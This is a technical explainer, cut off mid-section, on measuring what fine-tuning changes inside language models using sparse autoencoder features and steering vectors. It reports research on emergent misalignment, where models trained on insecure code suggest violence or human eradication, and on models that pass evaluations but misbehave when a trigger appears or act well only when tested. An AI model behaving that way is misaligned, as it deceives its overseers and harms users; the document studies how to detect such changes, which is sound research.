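# Measuring what fine-tuning changes inside a language model with sparse autoencoder features and steering vectors

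## Fine-tuning, sparse autoencoder features and steering vectors

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that already works. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into a chat assistant, or to fit an assistant to a narrower job such as answering medical questions. The model before the training under study (the starting model) and the model after it (the fine-tuned model) normally have the same layers in the same order, so researchers can run one prompt through both and compare the numbers each computes internally. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks these thousands of unlabeled numbers into many features, each of which a person can try to label. A steering vector is a direction in the space of these numbers that is associated with one trait or behavior, such as flattery or refusal.

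### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes by predicting one token after another. It turns each token into a list of numbers, which a stack of layers then processes. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how each part reads from a running total, called the residual stream, and adds its result back in. At any depth, the residual stream for a token is the sum of the token's original list and everything the earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model converts this total into logits, which are scores for which token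 is likely to come next (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*).

An activation is the vector of numbers in the residual stream at one layer for one token. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. A conversation of 500 tokens produces 500 activations at every layer, so anyone comparing two models has to choose a layer and decide which tokens to average over.

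Elhage and colleagues also point out that the residual stream has no privileged set of axes. If you rotate the whole space, and rotate every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model behaves identically. Individual numbers in an activation therefore need not mean anything by themselves. Rotation preserves lengths and angles, so directions are safer to measure than single numbers.

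### What fine-tuning changes

Training changes the weights, which are the numbers stored in the model's matrices. Activations exist only while the model processes a text, and the new weights produce different activations from the same text.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply pairs of a prompt $x$ and a desired response $y$. Training adjusts the weights to maximize

$$\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

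the log-probability of each response token given the prompt and the response so far. Reinforcement learning has no response to copy. The model writes its own responses, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This is a much thinner signal. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from an AI company, estimates that a supervised example supplies information in proportion to its number of tokens, while a graded response supplies a roughly fixed amount however long it is. At one bit per response, 10,000 math problems with 32 attempts each come to 320,000 bits.

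Updating every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced low-rank adaptation, which leaves an original weight matrix $W_0$ alone and trains only a small correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d$ by $r$ and $A$ is $r$ by $k$, where the rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 32 adjusts 262,144. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins with the starting model unchanged.

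Researchers often use LoRA in place of full fine-tuning because it takes less compute, but whether the substitution is valid depends on what they measure. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched the performance of full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized supervised datasets, and in reinforcement learning even at rank 1. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) examined the weights and found that the two methods produce matrices with very different structure. Two fine-tuned models can therefore perform alike but differ internally, so a finding about the internals of a LoRA model still needs to be checked under full fine-tuning.

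### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis says that concepts correspond to directions in a model's activation space, which would make those directions worth measuring. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) based its study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet on this hypothesis and the superposition hypothesis. A high-dimensional space has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, and under the superposition hypothesis, a network uses them to represent more concepts than an activation has numbers.

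Two operations compare an activation with a direction. The dot product multiplies the matching entries and adds the results. The cosine divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so it depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Suppose activations had just two numbers and the direction for politeness were (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1.

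| Activation | Length | Dot product with (0.6, 0.8) | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| (6, 8) | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| (10, 0) | 10 | 6 | 0.6 |
| (4, −3) | 5 | 0 | 0 |

When the direction has length 1, the dot product is the activation's projection onto it, or how far the activation extends in that direction. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) states that, under the linear hypothesis, the size of the projection reflects the strength of the concept. The dot product and the cosine can rank the same activations differently. The activation (10, 0) has a larger dot product than (3, 4) only because it is longer, and its cosine is lower. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a cosine of 0.2 can be far from chance, even though it would look negligible in two dimensions.

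The evidence for the linear representation hypothesis is decent but uneven. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes work that applied linear probes (simple classifiers that read a concept off an activation) to pretraining checkpoints. Concepts related to trustworthiness became linearly separable early in pretraining. But *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the name covers a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) concludes that a straight line approximates some behaviors poorly. Fine-tuning could change the representation of such a behavior substantially while barely moving it along the chosen direction.

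### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE is a small network that researchers train to rebuild activations from a few active features. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, a release of SAEs for every layer of Google's open Gemma 3 models, write its two halves as

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder takes an activation $x$ of $n$ numbers and returns $f(x)$, a list of $M$ feature strengths, with $M$ much larger than $n$. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds the results to the constant vector $b_{\text{dec}}$. The sum, $\hat{x}$, is the reconstruction of $x$. Many papers call the entries of $f(x)$ "latents" to distinguish them from whatever concepts the model uses.

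Training reduces the reconstruction error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ while keeping most feature strengths at zero. These aims conflict, and SAE designs differ mainly in the function $\sigma$ that determines which features stay active. For example, four features might have raw encoder scores of −1, 0.2, 0.9 and 3.

- ReLU sets negative scores to zero and keeps 0.2, 0.9 and 3. Since that alone leaves many features active, training adds an L1 penalty, a charge proportional to the sum of the strengths. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, note the side effect: the charge also shrinks the features that ought to be active.
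- TopK, the rule that Gao and colleagues chose, keeps the $k$ largest scores and needs no penalty. With $k = 1$, only the 3 remains.
- JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, learns a threshold for each feature. It zeroes a score below the threshold and leaves a higher one untouched, so thresholds of 0.5 keep 0.9 and 3. The penalty counts active features (L0) and ignores how strong they are.

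The choice can affect a before-and-after comparison. Under TopK, a feature's activation can fall to zero even if its raw score is unchanged, because fine-tuning raised another feature's score above it.

No SAE rebuilds activations perfectly. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs with between about 1 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the SAE explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The part an SAE misses can affect the model's predictions. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of a 16-million-feature SAE, its predictions worsened to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. If fine-tuning changes the part that the SAE misses, that change won't show up in any feature.

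Feature labels can also be wrong. People, or other language models, usually name a feature after reading the texts that activate it most strongly. The label for the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet fits its strong activations, but the feature also activates weakly on similar bridges and other tourist attractions. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet the much broader explanation "stop" still scored well on an automated test. Even an accurate label doesn't show what the model will do. Templeton and colleagues found features for lying and power-seeking, but warned that a model can have knowledge of lies without telling them.

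### Steering vectors

An SAE finds its features without being told what to look for, whereas a steering vector starts from a behavior that someone has named. An early version, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), subtracted the activation for one prompt from that for its opposite, such as hate from love. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over many pairs to reduce the noise. Each of their pairs repeats one multiple-choice question and differs only in the final answer letter, which shows the behavior in $x_i^+$ and its opposite in $x_i^-$. With $a(\cdot)$ for the activation at the answer letter in a chosen layer, the steering vector is

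$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(a(x_i^+) - a(x_i^-)\bigr).$$

This equals the mean activation on examples with the behavior minus the mean on examples without it, hence the name "difference of means".

To steer the model, researchers replace each activation $a$ at that layer with $a + \alpha v$ while the model runs. The multiplier $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value steers in the opposite direction. In Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, Panickssery and colleagues measured the average probability of the answer that accepts human correction. It was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. For sycophancy, the corresponding figures were 0.63, 0.60 and 0.56, so adding the vector did not raise the probability on that test. Large multipliers degraded the text.

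The procedure also works as a causal test. Adding a direction to the starting model tests whether it can cause the behavior, and removing it from the fine-tuned model tests whether the behavior depends on it there. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) ran both tests at OpenAI with the directions of single SAE features in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Adding any large enough vector disturbs a model, so the tests need a control. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses random vectors of the same length.

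A failed steering attempt is harder to interpret. Braun tested 36 behavior datasets on Llama 2 7B Chat and found steering more reliable when the individual pair differences pointed the same way and the two groups of activations were well separated. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports a consistent link between such separation and steerability across model families. A weak effect may therefore reflect a poor vector. Braun also extracted vectors for the same behavior using seven styles of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but steered about equally well, so an angle between two steering vectors is weak evidence of a changed model unless the extraction prompts were identical.

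### Emergent misalignment

Many experiments with these tools use emergent misalignment, broad misbehavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code. On prompts unrelated to programming, the model then suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated human eradication (recounted in Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). Wang and colleagues produced the effect with wrong advice on health, law or car maintenance, while correct advice on the same subjects did not cause it. Reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers also produced it. Because that reward gives the model so little information, they suggest that training may draw on a representation the model already has. Only 200 benign examples were needed to fully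 suppress the effect in the model trained on insecure code. Domingues and colleagues count only misbehavior that falls outside the training domain and isn't just a loss of ability, so giving bad medical advice after being trained on it doesn't count. They warn that reported rates vary with the questions, the judge and the scoring thresholds. Some researchers attribute the effect to a latent "persona" that fine-tuning strengthens, while others attribute it to the intent that the data imply or to the training process itself.

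### Why look inside at all

Testing behavior directly is simpler, and where it works it is better evidence, but it can easily miss rare behavior. If a model misbehaves in one reply out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 replies has about a 90% chance of including no misbehavior. An internal change might be detectable even on ordinary replies, and Wang and colleagues report that one SAE feature sometimes revealed misalignment before it appeared in their sampled answers. Direct tests also cover only what somebody thought to test, and Elhage and colleagues note that people keep finding unknown capabilities, some of them harmful, years after a model's training. A model that can distinguish a test from ordinary use could also behave well only in the test. Domingues and colleagues describe a related failure, in which some attempted fixes for emergent misalignment leave models that pass standard evaluations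 but misbehave when a prompt contains the right trigger.

Measuring a model's internals only partly avoids these problems, because activations come from running the model on some text. If that text lacks the trigger, the activations may look ordinary too.

Three questions about any measured shift need separate answers:

1. Did something inside the model change? A comparison of activations can answer this, provided the difference exceeds what turns up when nothing relevant has changed.
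2. Does that change cause the behavior? A feature for computer code may rise simply because the fine-tuned model now writes more code. Answering this takes an intervention such as steering.
3. Does the change predict behavior on new inputs? A shift can predict well without causing anything, and a real cause can stay silent until the right prompt arrives, so the answer has to come from prompts or models that played no part in choosing the measure.

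## Computing a shift in feature activations

A feature shift is the difference in an SAE feature's average activation, or in how often it fires, between two models processing the same prompts. The shift is simple to compute, but it is harder to choose what to average and to know how large a shift would have appeared anyway.

### From two models to a ranked list

Wang and colleagues developed the usual six-step procedure on GPT-4o. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated it on four models with public weights.

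1. Choose a layer and an SAE that reads activations at that layer.
2. Choose the prompts. Vetter and colleagues used 44 questions designed to elicit misaligned replies.
3. Run both models and pass every token's activation through the same SAE. Both groups skipped the system message, the standing instructions that open a conversation.
4. Average each feature's activation over the tokens of each prompt, and then over the prompts.
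5. Subtract one model's averages from the other's.
6. Rank the features by the difference.

Write $M_0$ for the starting model, $M_1$ for the fine-tuned model, $a_M(p,t)$ for the activation of model $M$ at token $t$ of prompt $p$, and $f_i$ for the strength of feature $i$. With $P$ prompts and $T_p$ tokens in prompt $p$, the mean shift is

$$\bar f_i(M)=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\frac{1}{T_p}\sum_{t=1}^{T_p} f_i\bigl(a_M(p,t)\bigr),\qquad \Delta_i=\bar f_i(M_1)-\bar f_i(M_0).$$

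The SAE has to encode each token before the results are averaged. Suppose a feature fires only above a score of 1, and two tokens score 0 and 1.8. Encoding first gives activations of 0 and 1.8, with a mean of 0.9. Averaging first gives a score of 0.9, so the feature doesn't fire.

Relevant features may appear at some layers and not others, so finding none at one layer is little evidence about the rest. Vetter and colleagues found features for sarcasm, manipulation and jailbreaks (prompts that talk a model out of its safety rules) most clearly in the middle layers. Features for prompt structure dominated the early layers, and features for output structure dominated the later ones. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) reports a similar result for Llama 3.1 8B, where the features with the most control over misalignment clustered around layers 7 to 11 of 32.

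Prompts that never touch on the changed behavior may not activate its features, while those close to it can activate the same features in any model. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) examined versions of Google's Gemma 3 1B with an implanted quirk about Italian food or military submarines. On prompts aimed at the quirk, the relevant features were active enough even in the original model to pass the threshold used when measuring one model alone. Subtracting the original model's activity from the fine-tuned model's guards against attributing that activity to fine-tuning.

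Averaging over all tokens also dilutes brief signals. A feature that fires at strength 8 on only one token out of 400 has a mean of 0.02. The work on open-weight persona features avoided this by reading just the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to start its reply. A few tokens, such as the marker at the start of a text, need special care because their activations are enormous. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* reports that SAEs trained on one model failed to reconstruct these activations in the other. The affected tokens made up less than 1% of the total, but the errors cascaded, and much of the analysis therefore had to exclude these tokens.

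The features whose activations fall most after fine-tuning deserve as much attention as those whose activations rise most. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, the feature that fell most after training on bad advice was one for clear, instructional explanation. Adding its direction back brought the misaligned models' misalignment scores below 1%.

### Other ways to score the change

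A feature's mean activation over a fixed set of tokens is the share of tokens on which it fires times its average strength when it fires. A shift in the mean therefore doesn't show which of the two changed, and changes in both can cancel out. For example, a feature that fires on 1% of tokens at an average strength of 50 has a mean of 0.5, and so does one that fires on 50% of tokens at an average strength of 1. If fine-tuning changed a feature from the first pattern to the second, the mean shift would be zero, even though the firing frequency would rise by 49 percentage points.

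Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, compared sets of active features instead. If $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the features active on the same token in the two models, their overlap is

$$J=\frac{\lvert A_0\cap A_1\rvert}{\lvert A_0\cup A_1\rvert}.$$

The SAEs kept 100 features active per token. If 50 of those stay active and the other 50 are replaced, the two sets share 50 of 150 distinct features. The overlap is then 0.33, which sounds like a bigger change than saying half the features stayed active. The overlap also ignores activation strength, so a feature whose activation falls from 40 to 0.1 counts as unchanged.

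Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, took the cosine between the two models' full lists of feature strengths, token by token, and averaged the results:

$$C=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p}\frac{1}{T_p}\sum_{t}\cos\Bigl(f\bigl(a_{M_0}(p,t)\bigr),\,f\bigl(a_{M_1}(p,t)\bigr)\Bigr).$$

This gives one number for the whole dictionary, and strong features dominate it. If every feature doubled in strength, $C$ would stay at 1.

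The last variant, used in the work on open-weight persona features, skips the encoder. It takes the difference between the averaged raw activations, then computes the cosine between that difference and each feature's decoder direction. No threshold affects the result, but a feature can score high merely because its direction resembles that of another feature that did change.

| Measure | What it compares | What it can miss |
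|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | Average strength of one feature | Rarer but stronger firing, or the reverse |
| Frequency shift | Share of tokens on which one feature fires | Any change in strength |
| Overlap | Sets of active features on one token | Any change in strength |
| Feature cosine | All feature strengths on one token | Uniform scaling, and weak features |
| Cosine with decoder direction | Mean activation change and one feature's direction | Changes that cancel in the mean |

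### How a small change can look total

Suppose a token's activation is (10, 1.1, 0.9) in the starting model and (10, 0.9, 1.1) in the fine-tuned one. The dot product is 101.98 and each vector has a squared length of 102.02, so the cosine similarity is 0.9996, and by this measure the activation has barely changed.

Now suppose the SAE has two features, one that fires when the second coordinate exceeds 1 and one that fires when the third does. No feature encodes the first coordinate. The feature strengths are (1.1, 0) before fine-tuning and (0, 1.1) after it. Their cosine and the overlap of the active sets are both 0, so the activation has changed completely as measured by its features.

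It takes both the threshold and the missing coordinate to produce the zero:

| What enters the comparison | Cosine |
|---|---|
| All three coordinates, no threshold | 0.9996 |
| Second and third coordinates, no threshold | 0.980 |
| All three coordinates, threshold of 1 | 0.988 |
| Second and third coordinates, threshold of 1 | 0 |

The large shared coordinate keeps the raw cosine near 1 for almost any values of the other two. Once that coordinate is removed, the threshold turns two changes of 0.2 into a complete switch. Real models have a similar coordinate. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that a single direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in activations in the middle layers of ten models. The two cosines also differed in one of Chopra's fine-tuned models, where the raw cosine at a late layer was 0.960 and the feature cosine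 was 0.557.

Neither cosine shows how large the change is without a measured noise floor, which is how far that cosine falls when nothing relevant has changed. If training on harmless data routinely moves the second and third coordinates by 0.2, a feature cosine of 0 is an ordinary result. If harmless training moves them by only 0.001, the raw cosine of 0.9996 comes from a movement 200 times larger than usual.

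### The same text, or each model's own replies

If both models process the same text, any difference in their activations must come from the weights, but if each model writes its own reply, the difference can also come from the text. For example, a model that has become sarcastic processes its own sarcastic words, and the starting model might produce similar activations if given the same words.

Running each model on both sets of replies separates the two effects. Let $g_i(M,R)$ be the average of feature $i$ when model $M$ reads replies $R$, with $R_0$ written by the starting model and $R_1$ by the fine-tuned one. Then

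$$g_i(M_1,R_1)-g_i(M_0,R_0)=\underbrace{g_i(M_1,R_0)-g_i(M_0,R_0)}_{\text{changed weights}}+\underbrace{g_i(M_1,R_1)-g_i(M_1,R_0)}_{\text{changed text}}.$$

Suppose the sarcasm feature averages 0.2 for the starting model on its own replies, 0.3 for the fine-tuned model on those same replies, and 1.0 for the fine-tuned model on its own. Of the total shift of 0.8, only 0.1 comes from the change in weights. Comparing the two models on the fine-tuned model's replies, $R_1$, can give a different split because the new weights may have a larger effect on that text, so both splits are worth computing.

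Changing the text can increase an SAE's reconstruction error more than changing the model's weights does. Galichin and colleagues trained SAEs on pretrained models and general text. Switching to chat conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and then switching from the pretrained model to the chat model added another 2–3%. The conversations came from a public dataset rather than from the models being compared, and reconstruction error is a cruder measure than a feature shift, but the experiment changed text and weights one at a time.

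*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares activations on fixed text within a single model. The model writes a reply under a neutral system message, then reads that reply under two contrasting system messages. Because the reply is the same both times, its wording can't explain the difference in activations. The paper notes that this difference shows that the model represents what it has been told about the speaker, but not that it would act on it. The same caution applies when the weights differ instead of the system message.

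Running both models on the same text can still bias the comparison. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that chat-trained models recognize their own writing, and that their next predictions become less certain after text inserted into their replies departs from what they were going to write. A reply written by the starting model is therefore familiar to that model but possibly unfamiliar to the fine-tuned one, and some of the measured shift could be a reaction to this difference. A reply from a third source would at least be unfamiliar to both. Stopping the measurement at the last prompt token avoids the problem because there is no reply yet.

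The SAE method in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) doesn't use the two models' activations at all. It passes both models' replies through a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and counts how many replies activate each of that model's SAE features. It includes the prompt with each reply because the meaning of "Yes, you should do it" depends on whether the question was about helping a friend or hurting them. The method can find differences that nobody thought to look for, but because it compares only behavior, it can't reveal internal changes that don't affect the replies.

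### Subtracting a benign control

Fine-tuning on bad medical advice teaches a model to give bad advice, but also to talk about medicine, in answers of a certain length and style. Vetter and colleagues therefore trained a second model on good advice from the same field and subtracted its shift:

$$\bigl(\bar f_i(M_{\text{bad}})-\bar f_i(M_0)\bigr)-\bigl(\bar f_i(M_{\text{good}})-\bar f_i(M_0)\bigr)=\bar f_i(M_{\text{bad}})-\bar f_i(M_{\text{good}}).$$

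The starting model cancels, so they could compare the two fine-tuned models directly. Features that rise equally under both kinds of training drop out.

Without a control model, it is easy to overestimate how much the content of the training data shifted the features. In the work on open-weight persona features, ten features chosen for their relevance to misalignment rose after training on bad advice. They also rose after training on good advice, by a smaller amount that is described as surprising in the write-up. If only the bad-advice model had been measured, the whole rise would have looked like an effect of the bad advice.

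The subtraction can also mislead because the starting model cancels. If bad advice raises a feature by 0.1 and good advice lowers it by 0.4, the result is 0.5, of which 0.4 comes from the good advice. Reporting both shifts against the starting model prevents this confusion. The subtraction also adds noise. The starting model is fixed, but each fine-tuned model is affected by randomness in its own training run. If these random effects are independent and equally large, the difference between two fine-tuned models has twice the variance of a comparison with the starting model. Vetter and colleagues used one random seed for all their experiments, so they can't say how much of any single shift another run would reproduce. However, the same kinds of features rose in four models, which is some evidence that the overall pattern isn't due to chance in training.

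### Chance and the noise floor

In an SAE with 131,072 features, about 177 would land more than three standard deviations above zero even if no feature had changed and every shift were normally distributed noise. In practice the count is lower because many features stay inactive. Vetter and colleagues found a nonzero shift in only 7–27% of features, depending on the model, with a small fraction of features accounting for most of the total. Even so, ranking features by shift will always produce a top 200, and someone will be able to find a plausible explanation for several of them even if their shifts are noise.

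The same reasoning applies to cosines. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, a random direction would have a cosine of about 0.07 with the closest of 131,072 other random directions. The work on open-weight persona features lists ten features for that model, and their cosines with the mean activation change range from 0.079 to 0.134. It is encouraging that all ten exceed 0.07, though the lowest does so only slightly. SAE features and activation changes are also spread less evenly than random directions, so the real chance level is probably higher.

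A permutation test replaces such assumptions with data. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) ranked features by how differently they fired on groups of replies. They then shuffled the replies between groups 200 times and recorded the largest difference across features each time. A feature whose original difference exceeds nearly all of those maxima is unlikely to have ranked highly by chance, however many features were tested. To compare two models, one could randomly swap the "before" and "after" results within each prompt. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) instead tries to limit the expected share of false discoveries. It uses knockoffs, artificial variables built to resemble the real features but with no relation of their own to the outcome, and keeps a feature only if it clearly outperforms its knockoff.

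These tests account for random variation from the choice of texts but not from training, which can be the larger problem. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) measured the variation from training in benchmark scores by repeating one training recipe and changing only the seed, which controls the order of the data and the starting values of the LoRA matrices. The choice of 1,000 test questions implied an uncertainty of ±3.4 percentage points, and the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. Establishing a noise floor for feature shifts likewise requires running several harmless fine-tunes with different seeds and repeating the full measurement on each.

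*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) reports such a comparison on model internals. The change from supervised fine-tuning was between 14.6 and 20 standard deviations from what different seeds alone produced, so fine-tuning can have an effect well above the noise. The paper also warns against using a noise estimate from a different kind of training. One public model family had only one checkpoint from the stage that trained on pairs of better and worse replies, so the only available estimate came from the difference between two later reinforcement learning runs, which might vary by more or by less.

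Detecting that something changed is much easier than detecting the right feature. *The Model Organism Lottery* measured what fraction of the most shifted SAE features were related to the implanted quirk, and set its noise floor at the 95th percentile. On generic prompts, the fraction exceeded that floor in one of twelve fine-tuned models.

### Whether another SAE would give the same answer

The features an SAE learns depend on its random initialization. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order and matched their features one to one. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its match. Only 30% of features were shared in a 131,000-feature SAE for Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% in a smaller SAE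 for Pythia 160M. Across nine runs of the smaller SAE, about 35% of features appeared in only one run. The shared fraction was lower for larger dictionaries, and lower for TopK SAEs than for ReLU ones. Many unshared features had good explanations, so each run seems to miss interpretable features that another would find.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report more encouraging results. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with 30%, because their matching rule was looser. It used only decoder vectors and let several features match the same one. More importantly, removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features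 fired less often and tended to detect fragments of words or punctuation. As a group, they also occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, though their individual directions differed.

Delisle and Tan found an exception when they ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened when each one was set to zero. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. The cause is the single direction that dominates the variance. A TopK SAE can rebuild it from several features that each point partly along it, provided their other components cancel, and each run finds a different combination. Setting one of these features to zero breaks the cancellation and makes the predictions much worse, so that feature looks important.

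In the two Gemma 2 models, where that direction is less dominant, 87% and 92% of the top 50 features had a match. Across whole dictionaries, more important features were still slightly more reproducible, so the result doesn't contradict Gerasimov and colleagues' finding. The problem occurs among the very highest-ranked features. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training the SAE and added it back afterwards, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred in the affected models.

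Seed dependence is a limited problem for a before-and-after comparison. Both models go through the same frozen SAE, so it can't create a shift by itself, but it can change which features top the list and how an analyst describes them. Repeating the analysis with a second SAE checks for this directly, and a theme that appears in both lists is better evidence than one feature with a striking label. Paulo and Belrose still regard an SAE as a "pragmatically useful decomposition", but not as a list of the features that the model truly uses.

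### Labels and causal effect

A feature's label comes from the texts that activate it, so it can be misleading about the feature's effect on the model's output. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a feature in Qwen3 1.7B whose top texts suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer", meaning a statement by a model that it is only an AI. Without steering, the model gave such disclaimers in 87.5% of replies to questions about its identity. Adding the feature's direction at high strength cut that to zero. At half that strength, the model took on the voice of a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of those replies were fully coherent. Steering with a similar feature in Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner result, replacing the disclaimer with a collective "we". A rise in such a feature after fine-tuning therefore may not mean that the model will give more disclaimers.

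A feature can also have a plausible label when the underlying model has learned nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs trained on language models with random weights still produced features with plausible explanations.

Labels are a reasonable way to decide which features to test, but steering is still needed to confirm what a feature does. Vetter and colleagues found that the size of a feature's shift did not correlate with how well it steered the model toward misalignment, and most of the 200 features with the largest shifts had no apparent connection to it. The researchers picked about 30 candidates per model by reading the labels, and a fifth of these induced misalignment when steered. In Gemma 2, the selected features reached an average misalignment rate of 4.63% at their best coherent setting, compared with 0.06% for random features from the same top 200.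 The gap was smaller but clear in Llama and Qwen.

*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on mathematical reasoning, then set the features with the largest shifts to zero, a few at a time, and tracked accuracy on a math test. It concludes that the training mainly affected a small set of features tied to particular abilities. Even if that is right, an SAE may not have been necessary. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen point to benchmarks in which simpler methods steered models better than SAEs did, and in which SAE features gave no advantage for detecting concepts.

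### What the SAE leaves out

An SAE trained on the starting model can describe changes only in terms of the features it learned from that model. If fine-tuning creates a new concept, the SAE has no feature for it. The concept will either be lost in the reconstruction error or appear as a mixture of old features whose labels don't fit.

It is unclear how often this happens. *Gemma Scope* (2024) found that SAEs trained on a pretrained model worked almost as well on its chat version as SAEs trained on the chat version itself. The paper suggests that fine-tuning mostly changes the weighting of old features and adds some new ones that matter less for predicting the next token. The new features could still matter a great deal for safety, since a rare behavior barely affects average prediction. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* reports that transfer worked for Mistral 7B and a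 small Qwen model but failed for the first Gemma 2B. Crosscoders, which learn one dictionary from both models, address the problem more directly.

An SAE can have a good overall reconstruction score and still miss much of the variance outside one dominant direction. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance in activations but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. If that direction holds a share $w$ of the total variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about $1/(1-w)$ times the overall unexplained share. For this model the factor was roughly 890.

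The SAE's reconstruction error is also partly predictable. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that a linear function of the activation could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its size. Larger SAEs mostly had trouble reconstructing the same tokens as smaller ones. The error could therefore shift systematically under fine-tuning, and a larger SAE may not capture what a smaller one misses.

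The size of the omission is at least measurable. Each activation equals its reconstruction plus an error $e$, so averaging over the same tokens as before and subtracting gives an exact account of the mean change:

$$\bar a_{M_1}-\bar a_{M_0}=\sum_i \Delta_i\,d_i+\bigl(\bar e_{M_1}-\bar e_{M_0}\bigr),$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$ and the constant $b_{\text{dec}}$ has canceled. The sum contains everything that a ranked list of feature shifts can describe. The bracket contains the rest, and comparing its length with that of the whole change takes no additional runs of either model.

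## Computing distances and projections with steering vectors

Comparing models with a steering vector involves a single direction that researchers choose in advance, whereas an SAE comparison covers thousands of features at once. Researchers compute three quantities with that direction: how far activations have moved along it (projection shift), how much the direction itself has changed (vector distance), and how closely the overall movement follows it (shift alignment). Papers call more than one of these "drift", although they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same pair of models.

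### Three formulas

Running both models on the same prompts gives average activations $\bar a_0$ for the starting model and $\bar a_1$ for the fine-tuned one. Applying the same extraction procedure to each model, with the same contrast prompts, gives the steering vectors $v_0$ and $v_1$.

Projection shift is how far the average activation has moved along the starting model's vector:

$$\text{projection shift}=(\bar a_1-\bar a_0)\cdot\frac{v_0}{\lVert v_0\rVert}.$$

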